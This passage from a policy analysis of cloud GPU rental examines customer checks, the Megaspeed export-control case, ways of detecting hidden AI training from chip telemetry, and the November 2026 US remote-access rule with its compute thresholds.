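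Anyone could find Alibaba's connection to Apex in Singapore's register, which lists Alibaba as Apex's ultimate holding company. Apex's accounts describe its business as "providing procurement activities", which suggests that it buys for others. But the contract records that Reuters saw do not identify the final users. They also do not establish that anyone in China used the chips remotely or that Megaspeed sent any there. Megaspeed probably knew who the end user was, but outsiders cannot trace the chips' use beyond Apex from these records.

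Investigators have looked at whether Megaspeed smuggled chips into China and at who really owned it. ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026) points out that the US government tolerated renting to Chinese companies, so that was not the suspected offence. Ownership matters because, under the ultimate-parent test, unlicensed sales to Megaspeed could have broken the rules if its parent had its headquarters in China, even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

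The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal investigation. Singapore's police confirmed their own inquiry in October 2025. Malaysia is also checking whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips, which would have needed a permit that the trade ministry says it never issued.

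Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's internal inquiry found no evidence of diversion. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that restricted Nvidia servers had been found in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang, but it found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted them. Bloomberg traced one rack's serial number to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, which declined to say who had bought the rack. Cloud customer records could not have identified the buyer, because a server shipped to another country has no tenant to record.

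On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* quotes the department's reason as a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diversion. That is a judgement about risk, not a finding that diversion took place. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. US prosecutors have announced no charges against Megaspeed.

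Screening for listed names can also miss a blacklisted company's subsidiaries. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* names all seven listed entities, including Swiftdata and four Megaspeed subsidiaries. The blacklist omits three of the seven subsidiaries in Megaspeed's 2024 accounts, the ones in Malaysia, Australia and the United States. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, the restrictions do not automatically extend to the Malaysian and Australian companies. A provider that screened only for the listed names would miss an order from either.

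### Nvidia's reported limit on Chinese customers

In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling data centre operators to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The newspaper's sources said that sales staff and regional managers had passed on the condition by word of mouth since the summer, and that it applied worldwide but only to future contracts.

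Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* reports that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it when AFP asked. The Financial Times had five sources for part of its account, so the report deserves some weight, but nobody has produced a written version of the condition.

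The missing text matters because the result depends on what an operator counts. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* describes the 51% as a share of revenue, while most reports call it a share of services. A Chinese customer with a cheap long-term contract could use 60% of an operator's chips but bring in 45% of its revenue.

The operator would also need to know whether to count account holders or end users. Company A is Singaporean, so all 1,000 of its chips are non-Chinese if counted by account holder, but half are Chinese if counted by end user. Apex, a Singapore company with a Chinese ultimate parent, raises a similar problem. A limit that counted only account holders would give operators a commercial reason to prefer Chinese users who rent through someone else, and customer records show the least about those users.

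### One controller behind several accounts

One person or company can also control several accounts. Many companies do this openly, with a separate account for each subsidiary or project. Others may do it to stay below a reporting threshold, to return after a provider has banned them, or to hide the size of a project.

Suppose Ms P wants 1,500 chips and her provider examines orders of 1,000 or more. She could place three orders of 500 through three companies. The provider can look for details that the accounts have in common:

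- **Owners.** The same person, with the same date of birth, behind all three companies is strong evidence of a link. But her 24% stake may have kept Ms P out of Company A's file. In that case only a search for H would find the account, if the provider had kept the ownership chart.
- **Payment.** Three accounts that draw on one bank account probably have a common source of money. A shared bank is worth almost nothing as evidence.
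- **Addresses.** A shared private office suggests a connection. Corporate service providers often give hundreds of clients the same registered address.
- **Administrators.** The same recovery telephone, hardware key or login key on several accounts suggests that one person can operate them all. That person may be a contractor with several unrelated clients.

A detail shared by several accounts is stronger evidence of common control when few unrelated customers would share it. Matching details also add more evidence when they are independent of each other. A company's registered address and its secretary's address, for example, may both come from the same service firm.

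The Straits Times found that one of Apex's directors had also been a director and secretary of Alibaba Cloud's Singapore company since 2016, and that Apex's registered address was in a building leased by Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada. Either fact alone could have been a coincidence, but together they are a good lead. The public register's entry for Apex's ultimate holding company settles whether Apex belongs to Alibaba.

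Comparing customers' registrations will not reveal a common controller that only rents chips from those customers. Company B could rent 500 chips each from Company A and two other resellers, with no owner, bank account, address or employee in common among the three. The provider would hold accurate files on three unrelated companies. It might still find Company B if Company B's staff administered all three clusters from the same devices, or if the clusters exchanged data.

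### Links across providers

Ms P could also place each order with a different provider. Each provider would then see one customer with 500 chips and could not find the other two orders in its own records.

To detect a customer who splits accounts across providers, someone would have to compare records that belong to competitors. Providers have good reasons to refuse, because customer lists are commercially valuable, privacy law restricts the sharing of personal details, and competition authorities dislike rivals exchanging information about their customers. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act partly solves this problem for American banks by protecting them from liability when, under certain conditions, they share information about people suspected of money laundering or terrorist financing. Cloud providers don't normally qualify, because the protection is for financial institutions.

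Providers could compare coded entries instead of names. A hash function turns a registration number into a fixed string of characters, and two providers that hold the same number get the same string. Hashing hides a value poorly when there are few possibilities. Singapore's telephone numbers have eight digits, so a computer can quickly hash all of them and find the one that matches. More complex cryptographic methods let two parties learn which entries they share and nothing else about each other's lists. These methods still need consistent entries, and they cannot identify an owner who is missing from the records.

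A government can compare providers' customer records without sharing them with competitors, but only if the providers' reports include customers' names. The regional totals that Heim and Egan proposed for smaller rentals would not include them.

Chip suppliers can also have sales records that cover several operators. In the Megaspeed case, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of both direct and indirect sales, which could bring together purchases made through different intermediaries. Those records would link the buyers of hardware, but not the tenants who rent from different buyers.

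The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses one form of splitting. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the rule's threshold of 12 million in total processing performance, the US measure of chips' computing power, applies across "individual or linked data centers". An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 chips. Two linked data centres with 500 H100s each would exceed it together, though neither would alone. However, the quoted phrase refers to links between data centres, and two unconnected rival operators might not know that they shared a customer.

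### What false matches cost

Comparing accounts in bulk can produce many false links. A provider with 100,000 business accounts has about five billion possible pairs. If its matching rule wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million, it would produce about 5,000 false links. One employee would need about ten months to resolve them at 20 minutes each, the time that the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed for checking a new customer. The provider could reduce the number by comparing only accounts with many chips, but it would then miss anyone who split an order into small enough pieces.

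Much of the harm from automatic matching would fall on innocent customers. When The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address, it found what seemed to be an interior design firm, whose co-founder denied knowing Swiftdata or Megaspeed. If the design firm rented cloud servers, an automatic address match could link it to a company on the Entity List. The newspaper treated a name match more carefully, noting that a former director of Apex had the same name as a former Alibaba executive but saying it had not confirmed they were the same person.

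Mistakenly suspending a large account quickly becomes expensive. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Company A's 1,000 chips cost $48,000 a day, whether or not it can use them. If a training run stops without warning, Company A also loses any work since the last saved copy and might miss a delivery date.

A provider can avoid most of this harm by treating a match as a reason to investigate. It can ask Company A to explain the shared detail, look for a second shared detail from a different source, and have a person decide before the account loses access. It has to choose its question carefully, though, because if it tells Ms P that her three companies share a recovery telephone number, she will use a new number for her fourth.

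## What the records say about purpose and intent

Suppose the provider has checked Company A thoroughly and learned that Company B uses half the chips. It then knows who the two companies are, but not necessarily what they want the compute for. Inferring their purpose from their identity is usually safe, because most companies rent chips for the business they are in. But the inference assumes that this customer behaves like most companies of its type, which identity checks don't test.

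### Capability, use, purpose and intent

Capability is what the account makes possible, and the reservation contract is good evidence of it. With 1,000 H100s for 90 days, Company A could train a weather model or a language model, or run a chatbot for many people.

Actual use is what the chips ran. For example, 500 of them might have trained a weather model while the other 500 trained a language model for Company B.

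Purpose is what the work is for. The same forecasts might go to rice farmers, an insurer or an air force. Intent is what a particular person means to bring about, and people in the same company can have different intents. Mr T may want to sell forecasts to farmers while Ms P hopes to offer the finished model to a military buyer.

Purposes also change, and records from the day of signing cannot show an intention formed later. Company A may have had no military buyer in mind when it signed the contract, and may find one a year after the reservation ends.

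### Stated uses and signed statements

The simplest way to learn a customer's purpose is to ask. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the customer declare its line of business, the workloads it plans to run and the regions where it will run them, and acknowledge a list of prohibited uses. An auditor would compare the declaration with company filings, annual reports and financial statements, and the provider would then submit a standard form stating that the use fits the business. They prefer auditors with local expertise because customers can falsify the papers they supply. The file would then hold signed statements from the customer and the provider, but neither would need to have seen a job run before signing.

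A dishonest customer will sign an attestation as readily as an honest one, so the signature is little evidence of how the account will be used. The attestation becomes useful later, when it can be compared with the actual use, and it is more useful if it is specific. "AI development" rules out almost nothing. If Company A instead attested that it would train one weather model on satellite and weather-station data, with no tenants and no military customers, Company B's presence on the cluster would contradict that statement, and an investigator could ask Mr T why he signed it. The identity record shows whom to question or sanction, even if it contains no clue to anyone's intent.

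The business profile is a different type of evidence because much of it existed before the order. The size of the order may look odd even if a staff of meteorologists makes "weather model" a believable purpose. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, took about four weeks to train on 32 of Google's own AI chips. A provider that knew this would want to know why Company A needs 1,000 chips for 90 days.

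### How much an odd order should raise suspicion

An invented example can quantify that doubt. Suppose 10 of 1,000 large accounts conceal a prohibited use. Six of those 10 place orders that look out of proportion to their business, and the other four have better cover stories. Of the 990 honest customers, 5% also place such orders, perhaps because they have just raised money or changed direction.

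| Invented figures | Order looks odd | Order fits the business | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals a prohibited use | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Honest | 50 | 940 | 990 |
| Total | 56 | 944 | 1,000 |

Before looking at the order, the provider should put the chance that a given account conceals something at 1%. Odd-looking orders are 12 times as common among accounts that conceal something (60%) as among those that don't (5%). By Bayes' rule, an odd-looking order therefore raises the odds of concealment from 1:99 to 12:99, which is a chance of about 11%.

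That shift is large enough to justify a phone call but not closing the account, because 50 of the 56 odd orders come from honest customers. If only one account in 1,000 concealed a prohibited use, an odd order would raise the chance of concealment to just over 1%, and the provider would face about 80 false alarms for each real case.

A second sign of the same strength would raise the 11% to about 59% if it were independent of the first. "Few employees" and "low revenue" are not independent, since both come from the customer being small. A good explanation for the mismatch would lower the figure. Agencia's lease was such a mismatch, and its new chairman's experience of data centres was a possible explanation.

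The 60% is the least reliable number in the example because concealers can adapt to the check. If they buy companies whose business suits the order, their orders may look odd no more often than those of honest customers, and an odd order would then not help identify concealers. A provider would also have to guess every figure in the table, since it cannot count the concealers it has never caught.

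### Counting the computation

Once the reservation begins, the provider has its own measurements to set beside the customer's statements. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing each customer has received, using this formula:

Total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. An H100's peak speed is about 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, so at an assumed utilisation of 40%, Company A's 1,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days.

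The provider knows the number of chips and the hours precisely because it bills for them. Utilisation is harder to measure, and where the provider can't measure it, Avellar and Grunewald would accept a default value or an estimate from power consumption. The choice matters because the total would be 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at 20% utilisation and 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> at 60%. The provider would then add up each customer's jobs, compare the sum with the billed chip-hours and report the totals twice a year.

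They rate these audits "Medium" for effectiveness, higher than the "Low" they give to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. That seems fair for audits that measure how much computing a customer received. The total limits what Company A could have trained on this account, but a customer can train more by also using other providers.

The total can also raise doubts about a customer's stated use. GraphCast's 32 chips could have performed at most about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in four weeks, and the total recorded for Company A is well over 100 times that. The difference might have an honest explanation, such as a finer map grid, dozens of experimental versions, or years of simulated weather. The total doesn't prove that Company A was building a weather model, but it gives the provider a reason to ask why the work needed so much computing. The records also list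 the whole total under Company A's name, though Company B's jobs account for half of it.

### Telling training from other work

Measurements of the chips can indicate the type of computing as well as the amount. Training repeats a cycle in which the chips run data through the model (the forward pass), work out how each of the model's internal numbers should change (the backward pass), and then update those numbers. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The cycle produces a regular pattern in a chip's power draw and memory use. Inference, running a finished model to answer requests, needs only the forward pass.

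Researchers have tried for several years to detect the rhythm of AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a 2024 result from *Governing Through the Cloud* that classifiers could identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Users in those tests had no reason to disguise their work.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they read nine of the chips' built-in measurements, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Its training labels were correct 97% of the time, and it mislabeled about 3% of the other work as training.

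Despite the 97% figure, most of the classifier's alarms would be wrong if training were rare. In the paper's data, 62% of the runs were training. Suppose instead that a rule allowed only inference on 1,000 machines and that 10 were secretly used for training. At the same error rates, the classifier would catch about 10 and wrongly flag about 30, so only a quarter of its alarms would be right. Flagging odd orders has the same problem, though the classifier is a far better test.

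Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds in which they disguised training and then improved the classifier in response. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips at once. This is encouraging for large accounts, though their biggest machines had eight chips rather than 1,000. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% against new disguises by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The method also relies on readings that haven't been falsified, and a customer who rents whole machines may control the software that reports them.

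An external sensor avoids that weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 types of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models absent from the data used to build it. They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested each disguise on a classifier built with recordings of the other three. For three of the disguises, it detected at least 99% of the training. For the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% once they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update.

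The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip, and their method requires someone to install and guard probes in the data centre.

An attestation raises the question of whether the customer is doing what it said. Kimpson (2026) tested a way to check this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded the current of one H200 GPU while it did the permitted work, which was inference and idling, and then flagged anything that looked different. The check needed no examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training and caught all 188 episodes in a day-long test, typically within three seconds.

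The check is only as reliable as its recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the alarm sounded almost continuously during honest idling, which made the mistake obvious. A dishonest operator could cause a less obvious failure by training while the inspector was recording. Adding 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm level made the check miss one form of hidden training, and no false alarms revealed the problem.

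Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adjusts to the detector. His monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a firm rate, but if each of Company A's 1,000 chips produced false alarms that often, staff would face about 2,700 a day. Staff would need a way to combine the signals before reviewing them.

Measurements of a whole building are easier to get but less informative. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 1,000 H100s draw about one megawatt, which is too ordinary a load to identify a site as an AI cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, so a forecaster running conventional simulations might be mistaken for an AI developer. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector for a facility's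 main meter, but it was tested on synthetic data and would also flag training that the rules allow.

Company A said that it would train a model, and Company B was training too, so a perfect classifier would report that all 1,000 chips were used for training, as declared. Kimpson's approach might one day distinguish a weather model from a language model by comparing each with a recording of the declared job. He tested it only on telling training from permitted work, which is a coarser distinction, and he lists how finely a verifier can define workloads as an open question.

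### The same workload for different ends

Training and inference are types of computation that people use for both harmless and harmful ends. A biology model can help design a vaccine or a pathogen. A model that finds security flaws in code can help a company repair its software or help an attacker break in. The two searches can be identical until somebody decides what to do with the results, and power readings can't show that decision.

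Even proof that Company A trained a weather model would not show why, since better forecasts help farmers decide when to plant and air forces decide when to fly. The purpose of Company B's language model is even harder to establish, because a general-purpose model may have thousands of later users, each with their own purpose. Software can also do harm that nobody on the account intended, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

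The amount of computing a customer uses is a poor guide to its purpose. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptionally large amounts. A threshold set to catch the biggest AI developers could therefore miss a small weapons project. That is acceptable if the threshold is meant only to find big developers, but it becomes a problem when officials treat customers below it as harmless.

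Looking only at training also misses a growing share of relevant activity. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that developers can get better results from an existing model by spending more computation on each question, or by connecting it to tools and letting it work on long tasks. A customer can do this without training anything. To learn the purpose of such an account, a provider would have to know what people were asking the model to do.

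### How far a provider can look inside

The customer's data, code and requests would be much better evidence of purpose than any usage meter reading. For example, satellite images of clouds in the training data would support Company A's statement, while years of radar tracks of military aircraft would be hard to reconcile with it.

Customers have strong reasons to refuse to let a provider inspect their data. A trained model may be the most valuable thing a customer owns, and some large cloud providers develop competing models themselves. Contracts and privacy law may forbid the provider from reading the data, and any access created for an inspector gives thieves another way to reach it. Some customers also use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while the chips work on it, so the provider could not read it even with a regulator's permission.

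The privacy problem is worse for inference than for training because, as Ansari notes, monitoring each query directly affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring each training run does not. If Company A ran a medical chatbot on its cluster, an inspector who read the requests would see patients' questions. The patients never signed Company A's contract with the provider, and probably don't know which provider it uses. Training data can contain personal details too, but a provider can often discuss a training run with the customer without opening the data.

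*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless argues for looking more closely, because an AI system's capabilities depend more and more on what happens after training, so tests of a model before its release will miss some dangers. The cloud provider is one of the few parties able to notice them. Most of the writers work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company is a large cloud provider, so they have some reason to know the practical difficulties.

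One proposal is to monitor customers in stages. One automated system would monitor a limited group of customers and keep logs only when it found strong signs of a particular misuse, such as work on pathogens. Another would detect unusual surges in computing. If both raised an alarm, the provider might have grounds to inspect selected raw logs, unless the activity matched the legitimate purpose of a verified user.

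Under the exception for verified users, a provider can use the identity record to decide whether to read an account's logs. Suppose an account suddenly runs thousands of searches for software flaws. If the record shows an established security company that does such work for clients, the surge is probably innocent and the provider can leave the logs unread. The record then protects privacy as well as helping to catch misuse. But the exception also makes a false identity more useful to an attacker, who could buy a small security company and get the same benefit of the doubt.

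Goemans and colleagues acknowledge obstacles to their proposal. Automated reading of requests is most feasible when the provider itself runs the model for the customer. When a customer rents the hardware and runs its own software, as Company A does, they think inspecting content might require advances in confidential computing. They also doubt that misuse would produce surges large enough to stand out, and question whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Their proposal is best read as a direction for research. The staged approach still seems better than routinely reading every customer's work, because it gives the provider a reason tied to a particular account before a person sees anything private.

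### Checking without reading everything

Several proposals are meant to test a customer's statement without exposing the customer's secrets. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is the simplest, because it doesn't use code, data or a model's contents. But detailed measurements can reveal more than they appear to. Gargiulo and Kulp point to earlier attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and internal numbers of AI models. A regulator that installed fast sensors would therefore need rules about who may keep the recordings and how detailed they can be.

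*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a more demanding method, in which an inspector repeats part of the declared work. In the usual design, Company A would save copies of the model at different points in the training run, along with the data it used between them. The inspector would pick a short stretch between two copies at random, load the earlier copy, repeat the training and check that the result closely matched the later copy. To protect Company A's secrets, this would happen in a data centre that both sides trusted.

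If enough stretches matched, the inspector could be confident that Company A had performed the computation it described. The inspector would then compare the declared work with the bill. Company A's reservation came to 2.16 million chip-hours. If its weather model accounted for only half of them, about 1.08 million would be unexplained, and Company A would have to disclose Company B or invent another job that could pass the same test. This comparison is a much stronger way to find a hidden tenant than an attestation or a classifier.

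It is also expensive and hard to arrange. Scher and Thiergart, writing about agreements between governments, call mutually trusted computing facilities "a tall order". A private provider could ask for something similar in a contract, but a customer with a choice of providers would probably go elsewhere.

One proposal is a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside each AI chip, compare the chip's memory with the declared work, and report only whether the two agreed. In late 2024, its proponents thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed this type of device as needing research and development.

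Another idea in the same work avoids the question of intent by limiting what the customer can do. A provider could give a customer a group of, say, 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow connection to anything outside. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's text but not the much larger volume of updates that chips exchange when many groups train one model together. A customer that says it only wants to answer users' requests would lose little by accepting this limit, and the provider would not have to trust it to stay out of a large training run. Company A could not accept the limit, because the weather model and Company B's language model each need 500 chips working together. The limit also would not stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

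None of these methods examines intent, which people reveal in emails, contracts and conversations. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. An investigator could learn more about the language model's purpose from an engineer at Company A who has seen Company B's training data and sat in on its calls than from 90 days of power readings. The engineer may know only part of the plan, or have a grudge against her employer, so the investigator would want documents to support her account. The provider's file on Company A would show whom to ask for those documents, though it would not contain them.

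## What the record proves to a regulator

A US export official may read the provider's file on Company A more to learn about the provider than about Company A. Several export rules apply only if a supplier knew certain facts when it shipped or transferred the hardware. Under those rules, a customer record is evidence of what the supplier knew, so an ownership chart in the file can either help or incriminate the supplier.

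### Knowledge and red flags

Under the export regulations, a supplier has "knowledge" of a fact if it is aware of the fact or of a high probability that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the supplier consciously disregarded facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning more. The regulations don't give a percentage for "high probability".

Some licence requirements depend only on the item and its destination, and a company that breaks one can face a civil penalty even for an honest mistake. A customer record matters more under rules that forbid knowingly shipping an item for a particular end use or to a particular end user. It also matters in criminal cases, where prosecutors must show that the violation was wilful.

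BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* is the agency's general "know your customer" guidance, written in the 1990s for sellers of goods. A seller that sees no red flag may rely on what the customer says and need not "go behind" it unless a rule expressly requires checks. If there is a red flag, the seller must ask about it, and the sale can proceed if the answer explains the problem. If the problem remains unexplained, the seller can drop the deal, or send BIS the facts in a licence application and wait. If it ships anyway, it risks a finding that it had knowledge.

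The guidance gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. It also lists customers with little business background and customers who pay cash for expensive items that buyers normally finance. A later entry covers orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, and specifically mentions advanced computing items.

A red flag requires much weaker evidence than knowledge does. In the invented figures used earlier, an odd-looking order raised the chance of concealment from 1% to about 11%. Few people would call 11% a high probability, but an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business is still a red flag. The provider's response then matters more than the original suspicion. If Company A explains that its forecasts use an unusually fine map grid, and the provider checks this with a meteorologist and keeps a note, the file supports the decision to go ahead. But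 the file is evidence against the provider if someone there wrote "too many chips for a weather model?" and nobody followed up.

A provider can't defend itself by keeping sparse customer records. BIS warns sellers not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use, and usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. If one of the provider's network engineers hears that a Chinese firm is running half of Company A's servers, the provider may count as knowing about Company B even though its KYC record doesn't mention Company B. An investigator would therefore want the engineers' emails and support tickets as well as the KYC record.

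### Customer checks before November 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS issued guidance on AI chips at the same time. The guidance advised exporters to check when a new customer was incorporated and where its parent company is headquartered. According to National Law Review (2026), it also flagged data centres above 10 megawatts. At roughly one megawatt per 1,000 H100s, that is about 10,000 chips, so a site that held only Company A's cluster would have been well below the threshold.

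A policy statement issued with the guidance warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese companies, and that the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning was about the models' purpose and did not target ordinary commercial training.

The chip-licensing rule of January 2026 made customer checks a formal condition. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS had presumed that it would refuse such applications, and now considers them case by case if the applicant meets a list of conditions. On customers, the applicant must:

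- confirm that no military user, weapons programme or listed party will get remote access to the chips;
- obtain a description of the recipient's KYC procedures and send it to BIS;
- give BIS a list of intended remote users located in China, Russia, Iran or any of five other places, or with a headquarters or ultimate parent there;
- verify, if the recipient rents out the chips, that it will not pass models trained on them to anyone missing from the licence, unless BIS agrees.

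The list of remote users is the most demanding of these conditions, because it gives BIS the names of the customer's customers before any chip leaves the United States. But it records only whom the recipient intends to serve, and the applicant gets the names from the recipient or another party to the deal. A description of KYC procedures is weaker still, since it shows how the recipient plans to check people, not what the checks found. BIS reserved the right to confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", though it may find that hard inside China.

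None of this would have applied to Company A, whose chips are in Malaysia. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the administration was also applying enhanced controls and KYC requirements, much like those in the scheme it had abandoned, to particular countries and deals. So before November, an overseas data centre's duty to check its tenants depended largely on the terms under which it had obtained its chips.

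### Whom the November 2026 rule binds

The remote-access rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so people must comply with it while the agency takes comments, which are open until January 19, 2027.

The rule's main provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips and the servers that contain them if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or is about to provide, more than 12 million TPP to or for covered companies. A covered company has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a group D:5 country. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

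WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the rule as binding anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, not just chip makers and server distributors. That includes a data centre operator that had no part in importing the chips, and the rule makes no exception for operators with American headquarters. The rule therefore binds Company A's provider but probably not Company A, which only rents the chips, although a regulator could argue that Company A is "responsible for" them.

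Company B's 500 chips should count even if it rents them through Company A, whether its own staff log in or Company A's engineers run the jobs and hand over the finished model. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule takes into account companies behind the direct customer and also covers customers that train or provide models for a covered company.

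Data centres in the United States appear to be outside the rule, because chips installed there, like RiCloud's, have not been exported. National Law Review points out that the rule restricts transfers only when they occur within a foreign country. Company B could apparently rent 5,000 chips in Virginia without triggering section 744.24. The 2024 customer-identification proposal never took effect, so it would not require the American provider to identify Company B.

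A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send the same chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. It exempts recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, but the exporter must then report to BIS every month. National Law Review reports that these filings must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users. A supplier must comply even if it doesn't know who the tenants are. If Company A's provider is a Malaysian firm with no American parent, its next shipment of chips needs a licence even if every tenant is a Malaysian university.

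### Counting to 12 million

An H100 scores 15,832 TPP, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the 12 million threshold. Newer hardware reaches it with fewer chips. By National Law Review's calculation, five racks of GB200 chips or four racks of GB300 chips are enough. The 32 GB200 racks that Indosat bought with INF Tech as its customer would total about 83 million TPP.

Company B's 500 chips have a combined TPP of about 7.9 million, well under the threshold. Company C, a second covered customer in this example, has its headquarters in Beijing and rents 300 H100s directly from the same data centre.

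| Customer | What the provider's file contains | Covered H100s in fact | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Singapore company, 1,000 chips | 500 (Company B's) | 7.9 million |
| Company C | Beijing company, 300 chips | 300 | 4.7 million |
| Data centre total | No single file | 800 | 12.7 million |

The data centre is over the threshold, but neither customer's file would show it. A provider that didn't know about Company B would count only Company C's chips and conclude that it could rent another 457 H100s to Chinese customers. The provider needs a running total across all its customers, and that total is only as accurate as its information about their tenants.

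A change in Company A's ownership could affect the total even more. If Company A came under a Chinese ultimate parent, which might happen if H bought the fund's shares, all 1,000 of its chips would count. Those chips total 15.8 million TPP, enough to exceed the threshold even without Company C.

The count also includes "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". A digital link is enough to qualify. An operator can tell which of its own sites it has joined, but it may not know that a tenant has used the tenant's own software to join two different operators' clusters. It is also unclear whether that would make the sites linked.

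TPP measures the capacity of the chips, not how long a customer uses them. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year receives over 300 times as many chip-hours as one that rents 800 for a day, but under the wording the law firms quote, only the 800 chips exceed the threshold. Egan and Heim's proposed threshold counted operations, so it would have ranked the year-long customer higher. A capacity threshold is easier to check because a supplier can calculate the capacity before the first job runs, but it is a poor guide to the size of the model a customer could train.

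BIS also relies on an older control from 2023, section 744.23, which depends on a customer's share of a data centre. WilmerHale reports that BIS now reads it as requiring exporters to get a licence if a covered company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the total compute. A Chinese company using 400 of a data centre's 600 chips would meet this test with only 6.3 million TPP. A supplier that checks only the new threshold could miss such a customer.

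### What a supplier must find out

To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier should be able to give BIS information about the foreign data centre's customer checks, including the broad ownership question discussed earlier. The supplier therefore has to learn something about companies it has no contract with.

If a data centre can't or won't give enough information, a supplier of AI chips must treat this as a red flag. According to National Law Review, the red flag "presumptively" gives the supplier knowledge unless it resolves the matter before proceeding. This reverses part of the older guidance, which let a seller rely on its customer's word if it had heard nothing suspicious.

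The presumption puts the supplier in the same position whether a data centre hides a Chinese tenant or honestly can't discover who invested in a customer's fund. That is harsh on the honest operator, but excusing inability would reward data centres for not asking who is behind their customers.

It is less clear how much information is "sufficient". The rule's phrase refers to information about the data centre's checks, which might mean every customer's name or only a description of the procedures and their results. A data centre worried about disclosing its customer list might offer a statement from an independent auditor certifying that covered companies use no more than, say, 8 million TPP. That would answer the supplier's main question without naming any customers, but BIS has yet to show whether it would accept such a statement.

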